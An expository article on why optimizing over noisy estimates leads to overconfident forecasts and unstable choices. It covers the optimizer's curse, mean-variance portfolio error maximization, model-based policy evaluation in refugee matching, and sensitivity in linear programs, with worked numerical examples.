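# Why optimizing over uncertain estimates gives overconfident and unstable answers

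## Choosing the best option when the inputs are only estimates

An optimizer is any procedure that searches a set of options for the one with the best score. A delivery firm's route planner is an optimizer, and so is a hospital committee that ranks treatments by their average result in a trial and adopts the top one. The procedure takes a list of options, a scoring rule and the numbers the rule needs, and returns one option, usually with its score.

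Some inputs to an optimization problem are known facts, like the length of a road, but many are estimates, such as next year's demand for a product, the effect of a drug, or the return on a share. The estimation error is the difference between an estimate and the true value, which the decision-maker can't see. Plug-in optimization treats the estimates as exact and chooses the option that comes out best. This is the obvious approach because a standard optimizer takes one value for each input, with no measure of how reliable that value is.

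An optimizer treats a return forecast based on fifty years of data the same way as one based on a hunch. Michaud and Michaud (2007), in *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization*, point out that a computer stores a 10% return estimate with 15 trailing zeros, while many investment professionals admit they are happy just to get the sign right. The optimizer then acts on differences between inputs that no statistical test could detect.

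Much of the debate about this problem has taken place in finance, where the economist Harry Markowitz gave it its standard form. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, considered an investor who likes expected return and dislikes variance, the average squared distance of the return from its expected value. Mean-variance optimization chooses the weights, or the share of the money in each asset, by trading expected return against variance. Its inputs are each asset's expected return and the covariance matrix, a table of the variances of the assets' returns and of how those returns vary together. Markowitz split investing into two stages, forming beliefs about securities and choosing a portfolio based on them, and analyzed only the second. The paper recommends getting the inputs from statistics and then correcting them by judgment, but its mathematics takes the investor's beliefs as given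 and has no term for how firmly the investor holds them.

### Promised, delivered and achievable value

Write θ for the true inputs, θ̂ for the estimates, and V(x, θ) for the value of option x when the inputs are θ. Let c be the option that looks best on the estimates and b the option that is truly best. Then:

- Promised value is V(c, θ̂), the chosen option's value as calculated from the estimates.
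- Delivered value is V(c, θ), what the chosen option is really worth.
- Achievable value is V(b, θ), what the truly best option is worth.

Delivered value can't exceed achievable value, because b is the best option. Of these figures, the decision-maker can see only promised value when choosing, and it can be higher than achievable value.

Broadie's 1993 paper, *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, drew the same distinction for portfolios, using the terms "estimated", "actual" and "true". In one simulation, Broadie gave five securities known expected returns of between 0.6% and 2.2% a month, generated 24 months of returns, and estimated every input from them. The third security had a true expected return of 1.4% a month, but its simulated returns were high by chance, so its estimate was 4.2%. An investor who wanted the highest return and trusted the estimates would have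 put everything into that security, even though the fifth had a true expected return of 2.2%. Broadie repeated the simulation and described this outcome as fairly typical for two years of data.

### A worked example with two assets

An error of that size makes the failure obvious. A much smaller one shows more of the mechanism.

An investor is dividing money between two assets. Each has a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of 20% and a true expected excess return (the return above cash) of 5% a year. Their correlation is 0.95, so their returns move closely together, as they would for two funds that own mostly the same shares. The investor wants the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is expected excess return divided by volatility.

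With the true inputs, every mix has an expected excess return of 5%, so the best mix is the one with the lowest volatility. By symmetry, that is half in each. Its variance is 0.20² × (0.5² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.039, so its volatility is √0.039 = 19.75% and its Sharpe ratio is 5 / 19.75 = 0.253.

Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 5.5% and gets everything else exactly right. When two assets have the same volatility, the best weight on each is proportional to its own return minus the correlation times the other's return (this is the two-asset case of multiplying the returns by the inverse of the covariance matrix):

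- First asset: 5.5 − 0.95 × 5 = 0.75
- Second asset: 5 − 0.95 × 5.5 = −0.225

Dividing each by their sum, 0.525, gives weights of about 143% and −43%. The negative weight is a short position. For every 100 dollars of capital, the investor borrows and sells 43 dollars' worth of the second asset and puts the proceeds, along with the original 100 dollars, into the first.

| Portfolio | Weights | Sharpe ratio on the estimates | Sharpe ratio on the true values |
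|---|---|---|---|
| Truly best mix | 50% / 50% | 0.266 | 0.253 (achievable) |
| Mix the optimizer returns | 143% / −43% | 0.277 (promised) | 0.243 (delivered) |

The strange weights are the half-and-half mix plus a side bet, in which the investor buys the first asset with 93% of the capital and sells the second short by the same amount. The side bet carries little risk because the two assets move almost together. For each dollar on each side, its volatility is 6.3% and its estimated return is half a percentage point a year. With so little risk, that estimated return justifies a large position. But the bet's true expected return is zero. It raises the portfolio's volatility from 19.75% to 20.6% and leaves the expected return at 5%, which gives the delivered 0.243.

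Half a point is also a very small error for a return forecast. With 25 years of data, the average yearly return of an asset with 20% volatility has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The difference between these two assets' averages can be estimated more precisely because they move together, but its standard error is still about 1.3 points. Broadie worked out a similar case for two securities with expected monthly returns of 1.5% and 1.0%, monthly volatilities of 7%, and a correlation of 0.5. To identify the better one with 90% probability, an investor would need at least 321 months of returns, or more than 26 years.

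### Three complaints that need separate answers

Critics of optimizers often conflate three questions: whether the predicted performance is too high, whether the chosen portfolio changes too much, and how much the investor loses. In the example, the answers to these questions are quite different.

The promised Sharpe ratio is about 14% too high. Part of the gap would exist without optimizing, because the investor overrated one asset and so even the half-and-half mix looks better than it is, by 0.013. Optimizing nearly triples the gap, to 0.035. The effect of optimizing is easier to see when the estimate is too low. If the investor had estimated 4.5% for the first asset, the weights would have been about −53% and 153%, with a promised Sharpe ratio of 0.253 and a delivered one of 0.241. An investor who always holds half and half is too optimistic after the high estimate and too pessimistic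 after the low one, so the errors cancel on average, but an investor who optimizes is too optimistic both times. This expected excess of promised over delivered value is called the optimizer's curse. It arises because the decision-maker uses the same faulty estimates to pick the best option and to predict its value.

Forecasts for an optimized portfolio can understate risk as well as overstate return. *The Dispersion Bias* (2017) analyses portfolios built purely to minimize variance, using a common statistical estimate of how the assets move together. As the number of securities grows, the risk forecast for such a portfolio becomes negligible relative to its true risk.

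The weight on the first asset went from 50% to 143% because one input changed by half a point. This is an example of solution sensitivity, which is how far the chosen option moves when an input changes. Collender, Subramanian and a co-author point out that a decision computed from estimates is itself a random variable, and it can have a large variance around the true optimum.

Solution sensitivity is different from the fragility of a fixed plan, which is how badly a plan already chosen performs when the true inputs differ from the assumed ones. Suppose the first asset's true return is 4.5%. An investor who already holds the 143/−43 portfolio then gets a Sharpe ratio of 0.208, while one who holds half and half gets 0.241. Neither investor has changed any weights, so this difference doesn't involve solution sensitivity.

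Although the weights look absurd, the portfolio does only slightly worse than the best one. Regret, which is achievable value minus delivered value, is about 0.01 in Sharpe ratio, or 4%. If the investor brings each portfolio to a volatility of 20% by borrowing or holding some cash, regret is roughly 0.2 percentage points of expected return a year, while the promised return is off by about 0.7 points. Similarly, in Broadie's simulations, many of the portfolios landed close to the true efficient frontier (the curve of the best available combinations of risk and return) but far from the point on it that the investor was aiming for. The example leaves out the cost of short-selling, and of trading back again when next year's estimate comes out differently. For a real investor, those costs could easily be the bigger part of the loss.

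The distinction matters in practice because fixing one problem may not fix another. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to pick the best treatment from a randomized experiment, treats overestimating the chosen treatment's value and regret as separate problems, and finds that the right correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about. Picking the treatment with the best raw estimate works well for limiting regret. So a company testing several versions of a web page can reasonably choose the one with the highest estimate, but if it also wants to tell shareholders how much the new page will earn, it should lower that estimate first.

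### How the complaint became famous

*The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (Michaud, 1989) made the problem widely known. Statisticians and economists had studied it earlier, but Michaud was writing for investment professionals and wanted to explain why so many of them ignored a method with such good theory behind it. He argued that the major problem with mean-variance optimization is "its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions". Without constraints on the weights, the method can do worse than splitting the money equally. "Error maximization" became the usual name for this complaint. Michaud still considered the method superior to many ad hoc techniques, and he recommended adjusting the inputs and adding sensible constraints.

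Michaud (1998) puts this more harshly in the later *Efficient Asset Management*, describing the process as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out". Within a few lines, he goes from saying that small changes in the inputs change the portfolios a lot to saying that the portfolios have little or no reliable investment value. The second claim needs its own evidence, because in the two-asset example the portfolio changes enormously but keeps 96% of the achievable Sharpe ratio.

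The investment researcher Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that the criticism of optimizers as error maximizers was hype. *Error Maximization*, a chapter in a practitioner's guide, accepts that estimation error misstates both the portfolio weights and the expected risk and return, but says optimization is "reasonably robust" to it in most cases, particularly in asset allocation.

In a comment on Kritzman's paper, Michaud (2019) revisited one of Kritzman's examples, a choice among the stock indices of eight countries with nearly identical returns. Michaud treated the historical inputs as true, repeatedly simulated 60 months of returns from them, optimized on each simulated history, and evaluated the resulting portfolios on the true inputs. The highest achievable Sharpe ratio was 0.37. The optimized portfolios averaged 0.30, while equal weighting achieved 0.35.

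Michaud runs a firm that sells an alternative method, but this is the right kind of evidence because it measures the loss directly. The loss is far larger than in the two-asset example, probably because estimates from five years of returns have errors much larger than half a point. This dispute therefore seems to depend a good deal on the size of the errors, so a general judgment about optimizers won't resolve it.

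### The same structure outside finance

The definitions of promised, delivered and achievable value apply wherever somebody estimates scores and picks the highest, whether or not the scores are in money. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) finds the same pattern, the maximum of several noisy scores, in auctions, decision analysis and the selection of statistical models. In an auction, each bidder estimates what the object is worth, and the winner is often the one who overestimated most. When companies bid for oil leases on Alaska's North Slope in 1969, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. This gap is what one would expect if the winners overpaid, though it doesn't prove that they did, since some of them may have known more than their rivals.

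The same problem can arise in public policy when a predictive model supplies the scores. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. They then trained a model on the simulated data, used it to choose the assignments, and used model predictions again to estimate the benefit. The predicted gain in employment was around 60%. They also sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*, and all but two had used a model's predictions in this way to evaluate their proposals.

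## Why the option that looks best is usually overrated

The optimizer's curse arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal the true value on average if somebody collected the data many times. The false 60% gain in the refugee simulation therefore need not have come from a bad model.

### Why unbiased estimates don't prevent it

As before, c is the option that looks best on the estimates θ̂, and b is the option that is truly best. The gap between promised and delivered value splits into three parts:

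V(c, θ̂) − V(c, θ) = [V(c, θ̂) − V(b, θ̂)] + [V(b, θ̂) − V(b, θ)] + [V(b, θ) − V(c, θ)]

1. The first bracket is c's lead over b on the estimates. It can't be negative, because the optimizer picked c for having the highest estimated value.
2. The second bracket is the error in the estimated value of b. It averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and the noise has no influence on which option is truly best.
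3. The third bracket is regret, which can't be negative either.

So the average gap is at least zero, and it is above zero whenever there is some chance that noise will put another option ahead of b. The errors don't have to be normal or independent. Leaving out the third bracket gives a slightly stronger result. On average, promised value is at least as high as achievable value, so the forecast tends to exceed what even a perfectly informed decision-maker could get.

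This is consistent with the assumption that the estimates are unbiased, because that assumption only covers an option chosen before seeing the data. The optimizer chooses c afterwards, and an option is more likely to rank first when its error is positive.

### How much disappointment to expect

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest example has three options, each truly worth zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is above zero unless all three are below zero, which happens one time in eight. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85. Since every option is worth zero, the expected disappointment (estimated minus actual value) is also 0.85. So if a company chooses among three equally good projects, and its estimate of each has a standard error of $1 million,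 it should expect the project it picks to fall short of its estimate by about $850,000.

Adding options makes this worse, but slowly. If each of n independent estimates has probability F(v) of being at most v, then the highest has probability F(v)^n of being at most v. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses this formula to show how the distribution of the highest estimate moves upward as n grows. In the table below, the figures for up to 10 options are Smith and Winkler's, and the last two come from the same formula.

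| Number of equally good options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the noise | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The disappointment is proportional to the noise, so halving the noise halves the disappointment. Cutting the list from 1,000 options to 10 reduces it by about as much, but may throw out the best option.

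Disappointment is greatest when the true values are equal, because the estimates then differ only through noise. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with evenly spaced true values and noise of 1 as before. Their original paper incorrectly gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 at a spacing of 1. After a reader spotted the problem, Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction, in which they attributed the figure to an error in their simulation and gave 0.54 instead. The old numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

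Smith and Winkler don't explain the error further, but the old figures closely match promised minus achievable value. If that is what the simulation computed, it left out regret, the third bracket in the proof. On that reading, the old and new figures together show how the disappointment divides:

| Spacing between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Promised minus achievable | Regret | Promised minus delivered (corrected) |
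|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

At a spacing of 1, the decision-maker picks the right option 73% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate still exceeds its true value by about half a standard deviation on average. Regret is highest at intermediate spacings, because a wrong choice loses no value when the options are equally good and is rare when they are far apart.

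As with the company testing web pages, the problem is the forecast, not necessarily the choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). When the estimates are equally noisy and there is no other information, taking the highest one is still best. When some estimates are much noisier than others, it may not be, because the noisiest options are the most likely to score high by chance. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward a prior value.

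Errors that the options share cause less overestimation than independent errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks an option with an inflated estimate. If the errors always go the same way, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, and the overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. Competing plans for one oil field might share errors in this way, since a mistake about how much oil is in the ground affects all of them.

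### Earlier versions, and how auctions differ

Others noticed the problem before Smith and Winkler. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investment projects. J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about "postdecision surprise" in managers' decisions in 1984.

The oldest of these statements is a 1971 paper on bidding for drilling rights by Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Arco. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to avoid a repeat of a sale in which Arco had won everything it bid on and then struggled with its budget for a couple of years. They argued that even when a company's estimates are right on average over all the tracts it bids on, they tend to be too high for the ones it wins, an effect known as the auction winner's curse. Thaler (1988)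 suggests demonstrating it by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid will probably be above it.

Many writers, including Bastani and colleagues, also call the optimizer's curse the "winner's curse". The mathematics is similar, but the situations differ. In an auction, bidders can't see each other's estimates, and winning is bad news because it suggests that everyone else thought the object was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower, which changes both the chance of winning and the price. An optimizer has all the estimates from the start and isn't competing with anyone. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would make the forecast more realistic without changing the choice.

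### The same effect in a portfolio

An investor choosing portfolio weights has a continuum of options instead of a list. The size of the curse still has an exact formula if the investor knows the covariance matrix and estimates only the expected returns. Kan and Zhou (2005) derive the delivered performance in the result below in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, and Paulsen and Söhl (2016) derive the gap between promised and delivered performance in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*.

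There are N assets with true expected excess returns μ and covariance matrix Σ. The investor's utility from weights w is

U(w) = w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw,

which is expected excess return minus a penalty for variance. The number γ is the investor's risk aversion. Utility in this form is itself a yearly return: the certain return above cash that the investor would like just as much as the risky portfolio. The best weights are Σ⁻¹μ/γ, and they give an achievable utility of θ²/(2γ), where θ² = μ′Σ⁻¹μ is the square of the highest achievable Sharpe ratio. (In this subsection, θ is that single number and no longer the list of true inputs.)

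The investor estimates μ by the average return over T years. The estimate is μ̂ = μ + ν, where the error ν has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ/T. Plug-in optimization gives the weights Σ⁻¹μ̂/γ.

1. Putting these weights and the estimated returns into the utility formula gives a promised utility of μ̂′Σ⁻¹μ̂/(2γ).
2. Expanding the numerator gives θ² + 2μ′Σ⁻¹ν + ν′Σ⁻¹ν. The middle term averages zero. The last term is a sum of N squared errors, each averaging 1/T once Σ⁻¹ has put them on a common scale and removed their correlations, so it averages N/T.
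3. Expected promised utility is therefore (θ² + N/T)/(2γ).
4. For delivered utility, the weights stay the same but the true returns replace the estimates, which gives (μ′Σ⁻¹μ̂ − ½ μ̂′Σ⁻¹μ̂)/γ. The first term in the bracket averages θ² and the second averages ½(θ² + N/T), so expected delivered utility is (θ² − N/T)/(2γ).

On average, the utility the investor forecasts is N/(2γT) above the best achievable utility, and the utility the investor gets is N/(2γT) below it. Paulsen and Söhl call the first gap "noise fit" and the second "estimation error".

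As an example, take ten assets with an achievable Sharpe ratio of 0.5, so that θ² = 0.25, and an investor with a risk aversion of 5:

| Years of data | N/T | Promised utility | Achievable utility | Delivered utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 7.5% | 2.5% | −2.5% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

With 20 years of data, the optimizer's estimates make its portfolio look as good as a guaranteed return of 7.5% a year above cash, but on average the investor would do better in cash. Kan and Zhou point out that this happens whenever θ² is less than N/T, or here, with less than 40 years of data. Collecting daily instead of yearly returns wouldn't help much, because the average return over a period depends only on where prices start and end.

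More frequent data do help with the covariance matrix, which real investors also have to estimate. When it is estimated from 50 years of monthly returns on these ten assets, Kan and Zhou's formula gives a delivered utility of about 0.3% instead of 0.5%. With few assets and a long history, most of the loss comes from errors in the expected returns, but the covariance matrix matters more when there are many assets.

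The gap between promised and delivered utility, N/(γT), doesn't depend on θ² or on the correlations. When choosing from a list, the curse fades if one option is clearly ahead, because small errors no longer change the choice. But a portfolio can always shift a little, so every error changes it. Shared errors don't reduce the gap either. In the earlier two-asset example, the high correlation made the difference between the returns easier to estimate but also led to a bigger bet on it, and on average these two effects cancel exactly.

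Some of the lost utility comes from investing too much rather than from picking the wrong mix. When estimates overstate how good the portfolio is, they also make a large position look justified. The Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on the size of the position, and it falls less than utility does. With 50 years of data, the ten-asset investor gets an average Sharpe ratio of about 0.38, which is three quarters of the achievable 0.5, but only a fifth of the achievable utility.

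Paulsen and Söhl also provide a correction that uses only observable numbers. If a portfolio optimized over N assets and T years of data has an in-sample Sharpe ratio of R, an unbiased estimate of its out-of-sample Sharpe ratio is R − (N − 1)/(TR). With six assets, ten years of data and an in-sample ratio of 1, the estimate is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5, half the in-sample ratio. The formula assumes that the errors are pure noise around the true returns.

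### Accurate models and split samples

Companies and governments increasingly use optimizers to make thousands of small choices, such as which discount to offer each customer. A rule that assigns an option to each person is called a policy, and each choice it makes is a small contest between noisy estimates. One might hope that the errors would cancel over so many people. But each choice favors overestimates, so the biases add up. (The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where a program repeatedly takes the maximum of its own value estimates.)

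Evaluating a policy is hard because the data show only what happened to each person under the option they got. The usual solution is to train a model on past data and use it to predict what would have happened under the other options. Of the 53 papers in Bastani and colleagues' survey that did this, 35 evaluated the policy with the same model used to choose it. Many gave no justification. The most common justification, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted well, while 19 papers cited the stability of the results under small changes to the data. Only nine reported a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the use of an optimizer to choose the policy.

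Four papers set aside part of the data, trained a second model on it, and used that model to evaluate the policy, which sounds much safer. This works if noise is the only problem. The second model's errors are unrelated to the choice of policy, so unbiased estimates stay unbiased, as if somebody had chosen the policy before seeing the data. Splitting the data is enough for a company that tests a few versions of a web page and will show every visitor the same one, because the average result for each version is an unbiased estimate.

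Models that make a separate prediction for each person are usually biased. Let R(x, t) be the amount by which the model would overestimate, on average over many datasets, the true average outcome for people with characteristics x who get option t. This bias shifts the model's evaluation of a policy by the average of R over the people and the options the policy assigns them. A model fitted the same way to a second dataset has new noise but the same R. If the policy selects cases where R is positive, the second model will therefore also overestimate the policy on average.

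Bastani and colleagues constructed two examples to show how overrated the chosen option can be. In the first, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth. The options are doses between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line up to a dose of, for example, 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A researcher has unlimited, noise-free data on random doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum outcome, because it is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range. But the line keeps rising, so the optimizer picks a dose of 1, where the model predicts 99.5% of the maximum outcome and the true outcome is zero. Splitting the sample can't help, because each half would produce the same line.

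Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden drop like that is artificial. Their second example is subtler, because the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship. The problem there is regularization, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps a model from fitting noise.

Suppose nearly all past refugees went to city B and very few to city A. A refugee's outcome is b times some personal trait x (with b positive), regardless of city. The model has one coefficient for x and another for the extra effect of x in city B. The true values are b and 0. Since almost everyone in the data is in B, the data give a good estimate of the coefficients' sum but little information about each one. The model is fitted with ridge regression, a form of regularization that penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. For a given sum of the coefficients, this penalty is smallest when they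 are equal, so both estimates end up close to b/2.

The model's predictions are right in city B, but in city A it predicts bx/2 when the truth is bx. When x is negative, bx/2 is higher than bx, so the optimizer sends everyone with a negative x to A and reports a false gain. If x has a standard normal distribution, this false gain is about 0.2b per person. The model looks accurate because its errors are in a city where hardly anyone has lived. It's also stable, since ridge regression shrinks the coefficient in the same way on every sample.

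Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can persist while the model's measured error shrinks to zero, but their proof assumes that the share of refugees sent to city A shrinks as the dataset grows. If that share stayed fixed, enough data would separate the two coefficients and the false gain would disappear. So the example applies to options that are rare relative to the size of the dataset. In practice there are often many such options, especially when an option is a particular city for a person from a particular country.

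The refugee simulation was meant to be closer to real use. Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work was half a personal effect and half a city effect, with no interaction. Because each city had a fixed number of places, moving people around could change who found work but not how many. Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 refugees and assigned another 1,000 to 43 cities. The false 60% gain came from gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model used in the original research on refugee matching. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains. Retraining the models on resampled data, a common check, reduced the false gain for the boosted trees but left it large, and increased it for one of the other models.

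### Evaluating a policy without a model

Inverse probability weighting avoids the problem by using observed outcomes instead of predictions. It requires data in which options were assigned at random with known probabilities. The evaluator finds the people who got the option that the new policy would have given them, and divides each person's outcome by the probability of that assignment. The estimate is the sum of these values divided by the total number of people in the data.

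Suppose the policy would send a certain refugee to a city where the old system sent 10% of people. There is a 10% chance that the data show how this refugee did in that city, in which case we multiply the outcome by ten. Otherwise, we count it as zero. On average, this gives exactly the refugee's outcome in that city. The estimate doesn't use R, so errors in R can't inflate it.

The evaluation data still have to be separate from the data used to choose the policy, or the optimizer could choose a policy that looks good only because of chance outcomes. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, note that only the assignments and outcomes need to be held out, so the optimizer can use the characteristics of the people in the evaluation data.

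Inverse probability weighting can be noisy because it uses only the people whose actual city matches the policy's choice. If the 43 cities were equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 simulated refugees would match, and the estimate would depend on those 23. In the simulation, the method was right on average but too noisy to be of much use. Augmented inverse probability weighting starts from a model's predictions and uses the matched people to correct them. With known probabilities and held-out data, it stays unbiased however bad the model is, and it is less noisy if the model is good.

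Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, which is enough to train a convincing model but not enough to check the policy without one. The model's estimate is then precise and optimistic, and the unbiased estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who also did the original refugee-matching work, ran this kind of check in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They used records from a large American resettlement agency that had assigned refugees to cities more or less at random. In the data from the original 2018 study, 33.7% of refugees found work, and the model predicted that better matching would add 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave 14.2 points and the augmented version gave 9.6. Across other datasets and variations, the model's estimate was sometimes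 above the unbiased ones and sometimes below.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse didn't drive their original results. They suggest that regularization may have made their models too cautious by shrinking real differences in how well each refugee would do in each city. This is plausible, even though regularization created a false difference in the two-city example, because the direction of the bias depends on the true outcomes. The simulation by Bastani and colleagues had no real differences of this kind, so any gain had to be an error, as with Smith and Winkler's three worthless options. Bastani and colleagues say that their simulation doesn't prove the real policies ineffective.

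Still, "didn't drive" is a strong conclusion for such noisy estimates. The 95% confidence interval is −0.4 to 28.8 for the 14.2-point estimate and −4.5 to 23.6 for the 9.6-point estimate. Most of the other variations gave intervals that exclude zero, so better matching probably does help, but the true gain could easily be half the model's prediction or well above it. Halving the width of those intervals would require roughly four times as many refugees.

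## Why a small change in the inputs can overturn the answer

The optimizer's curse concerns the estimated value of the chosen option, but errors in the estimates can also make the choice itself unstable. In the two-asset example, a half-point error in one return estimate moved the first asset's weight from 50% to 143%. Swings like this are most likely when some options are close substitutes, when the best solution is at a corner of the region the constraints allow, or when very different options are almost equally good.

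### Close substitutes

As before, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ/γ, where γ is risk aversion. They are so sensitive to the inputs because of Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix.

In the two-asset example, each asset's variance is 0.20² = 0.04 and their covariance is 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038. Multiplying by this covariance matrix scales a pair of equal numbers by 0.04 + 0.038 = 0.078, and a pair of opposite numbers, such as 1 and −1, by 0.04 − 0.038 = 0.002. These factors are the matrix's eigenvalues. They are also portfolio variances when the squared weights add up to 1. A portfolio that holds both assets equally has a variance of 0.078, and one that buys the first and sells an equal amount of the second short has a variance of 0.002.

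Multiplying by the inverse means dividing by the same factors. The estimates of 5.5% and 5% consist of a shared part, 5.25% for each asset, and a difference part, +0.25% for the first and −0.25% for the second:

- Shared part: 0.0525 / 0.078 = 0.673 for each asset
- Difference part: 0.0025 / 0.002 = 1.25 for the first asset and −1.25 for the second

Adding these gives 1.923 and −0.577, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights of 143% and −43%. The shared part of the returns is 21 times as large as the difference part, but the difference part has almost twice the effect on the weights.

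The optimizer also divides errors in the estimated returns by 0.078 for the shared part and 0.002 for the difference, so an error in the difference moves the weights 39 times as much as an equal error in the shared part. For an investor with a risk aversion of 5, overestimating both returns by one percentage point adds about 2.6 percentage points to each weight. Overestimating the first return by one percentage point and underestimating the second by the same amount adds 100 percentage points to the first weight and subtracts 100 from the second.

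The condition number of a covariance matrix is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and a matrix with a high condition number is called ill-conditioned. For two equally volatile assets with correlation ρ, the condition number is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 3 at a correlation of 0.5, 39 at 0.95 and 199 at 0.99. The sensitivity comes from the low risk of buying one asset and shorting the other, so more precise arithmetic wouldn't remove it.

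Palczewski and Palczewski (2014), in *Theoretical and empirical estimates of mean-variance portfolio sensitivity*, measure instability by the average squared distance between the estimated weights and the best ones. If the investor knows the covariance matrix but estimates the returns from T years of data, this average is the sum of the reciprocals of the matrix's eigenvalues, divided by γ²T, where γ is risk aversion. In the two-asset example, with 25 years of data and a risk aversion of 5, it is 0.82, and the small eigenvalue accounts for more than 97% of that. The typical error in each weight is about 64 percentage points, while the best weight is only 13% in each asset, with the rest in cash. If the two assets were uncorrelated, the typical error would be 20 points and the best weight 25%.

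Errors in the covariance matrix matter too, because they also pass through the inverse. Differentiating the formula for the weights shows that a small error E in the matrix has about the same effect as an error of −γEw in the expected returns, where w is the vector of weights. If the investor gets both returns right but estimates the first asset's volatility at 21% instead of 20%, the best mix appears to be 2% in the first asset and 98% in the second. An error of about a quarter of a point in the difference between the returns would have produced the same mix.

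Errors in expected returns are still the bigger problem, because returns are much harder to estimate. With 25 years of monthly data, the difference between the two volatilities has a standard error of about 0.36 points. An error of that size affects the weights about as much as an error of 0.09 points in the return difference. The standard error of the return difference is 1.3 points, so a typical volatility error has about 7% of the effect of a typical return error. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) uses a similar first-order calculation to explain why errors in expected returns dominate.

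The share is sometimes higher. In eight sets of stock and bond data, Palczewski and Palczewski found that covariance errors typically accounted for 28% of the variability of the weights with monthly data and 14% with weekly data, assuming that the market has a Sharpe ratio of 1. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the shares fall to about 15% and 7%. The 7% in the two-asset example is roughly what one would expect, since it uses monthly data and its achievable Sharpe ratio is only about 0.25. Better return forecasts would therefore remove most, but not all, of the instability in the weights.

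### Corners

In a linear program, the score and the constraints are linear, meaning each is a sum of quantities multiplied by constants. A small change in the inputs can therefore change the best choice abruptly.

Suppose a farmer has 100 hectares of land and 300 units of water. A hectare of wheat needs 2 units of water and a hectare of maize needs 4. The plans that satisfy both limits form a four-sided region, with corners at no crops, 100 hectares of wheat, 50 hectares of each crop, and 75 hectares of maize. Because profit is linear, some corner is always among the best plans. Wheat earns €400 a hectare, and the farmer has to estimate the profit on maize:

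| Estimated profit on maize (€ per hectare) | Best plan (hectares of wheat / maize) | Estimated total profit (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 399 | 100 / 0 | 40,000 |
| 401 | 50 / 50 | 40,050 |
| 600 | 50 / 50 | 50,000 |
| 799 | 50 / 50 | 59,950 |
| 801 | 0 / 75 | 60,075 |

Raising the estimate from €401 to €799 does not change the plan, but raising it by another €2 removes all the wheat and leaves 25 hectares empty. Someone who tested the plan by varying the estimate between €500 and €700 would conclude that it was stable.

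In *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, Spitzer and Sanson (2026) call the largest distance the estimates can move, in any direction, without changing the best decision the "stability radius". If the farmer might be wrong about both crops, the stability radius is about €89 when the estimate for maize is €600, but only €7 when it is €410. The radius is proportional to the scale of the estimates, so the size of the errors matters only relative to the estimates. Spitzer and Sanson study how to train predictive models to make better decisions. Stability makes this harder because a slightly better prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged, which gives the training procedure no information about which way to adjust the model.

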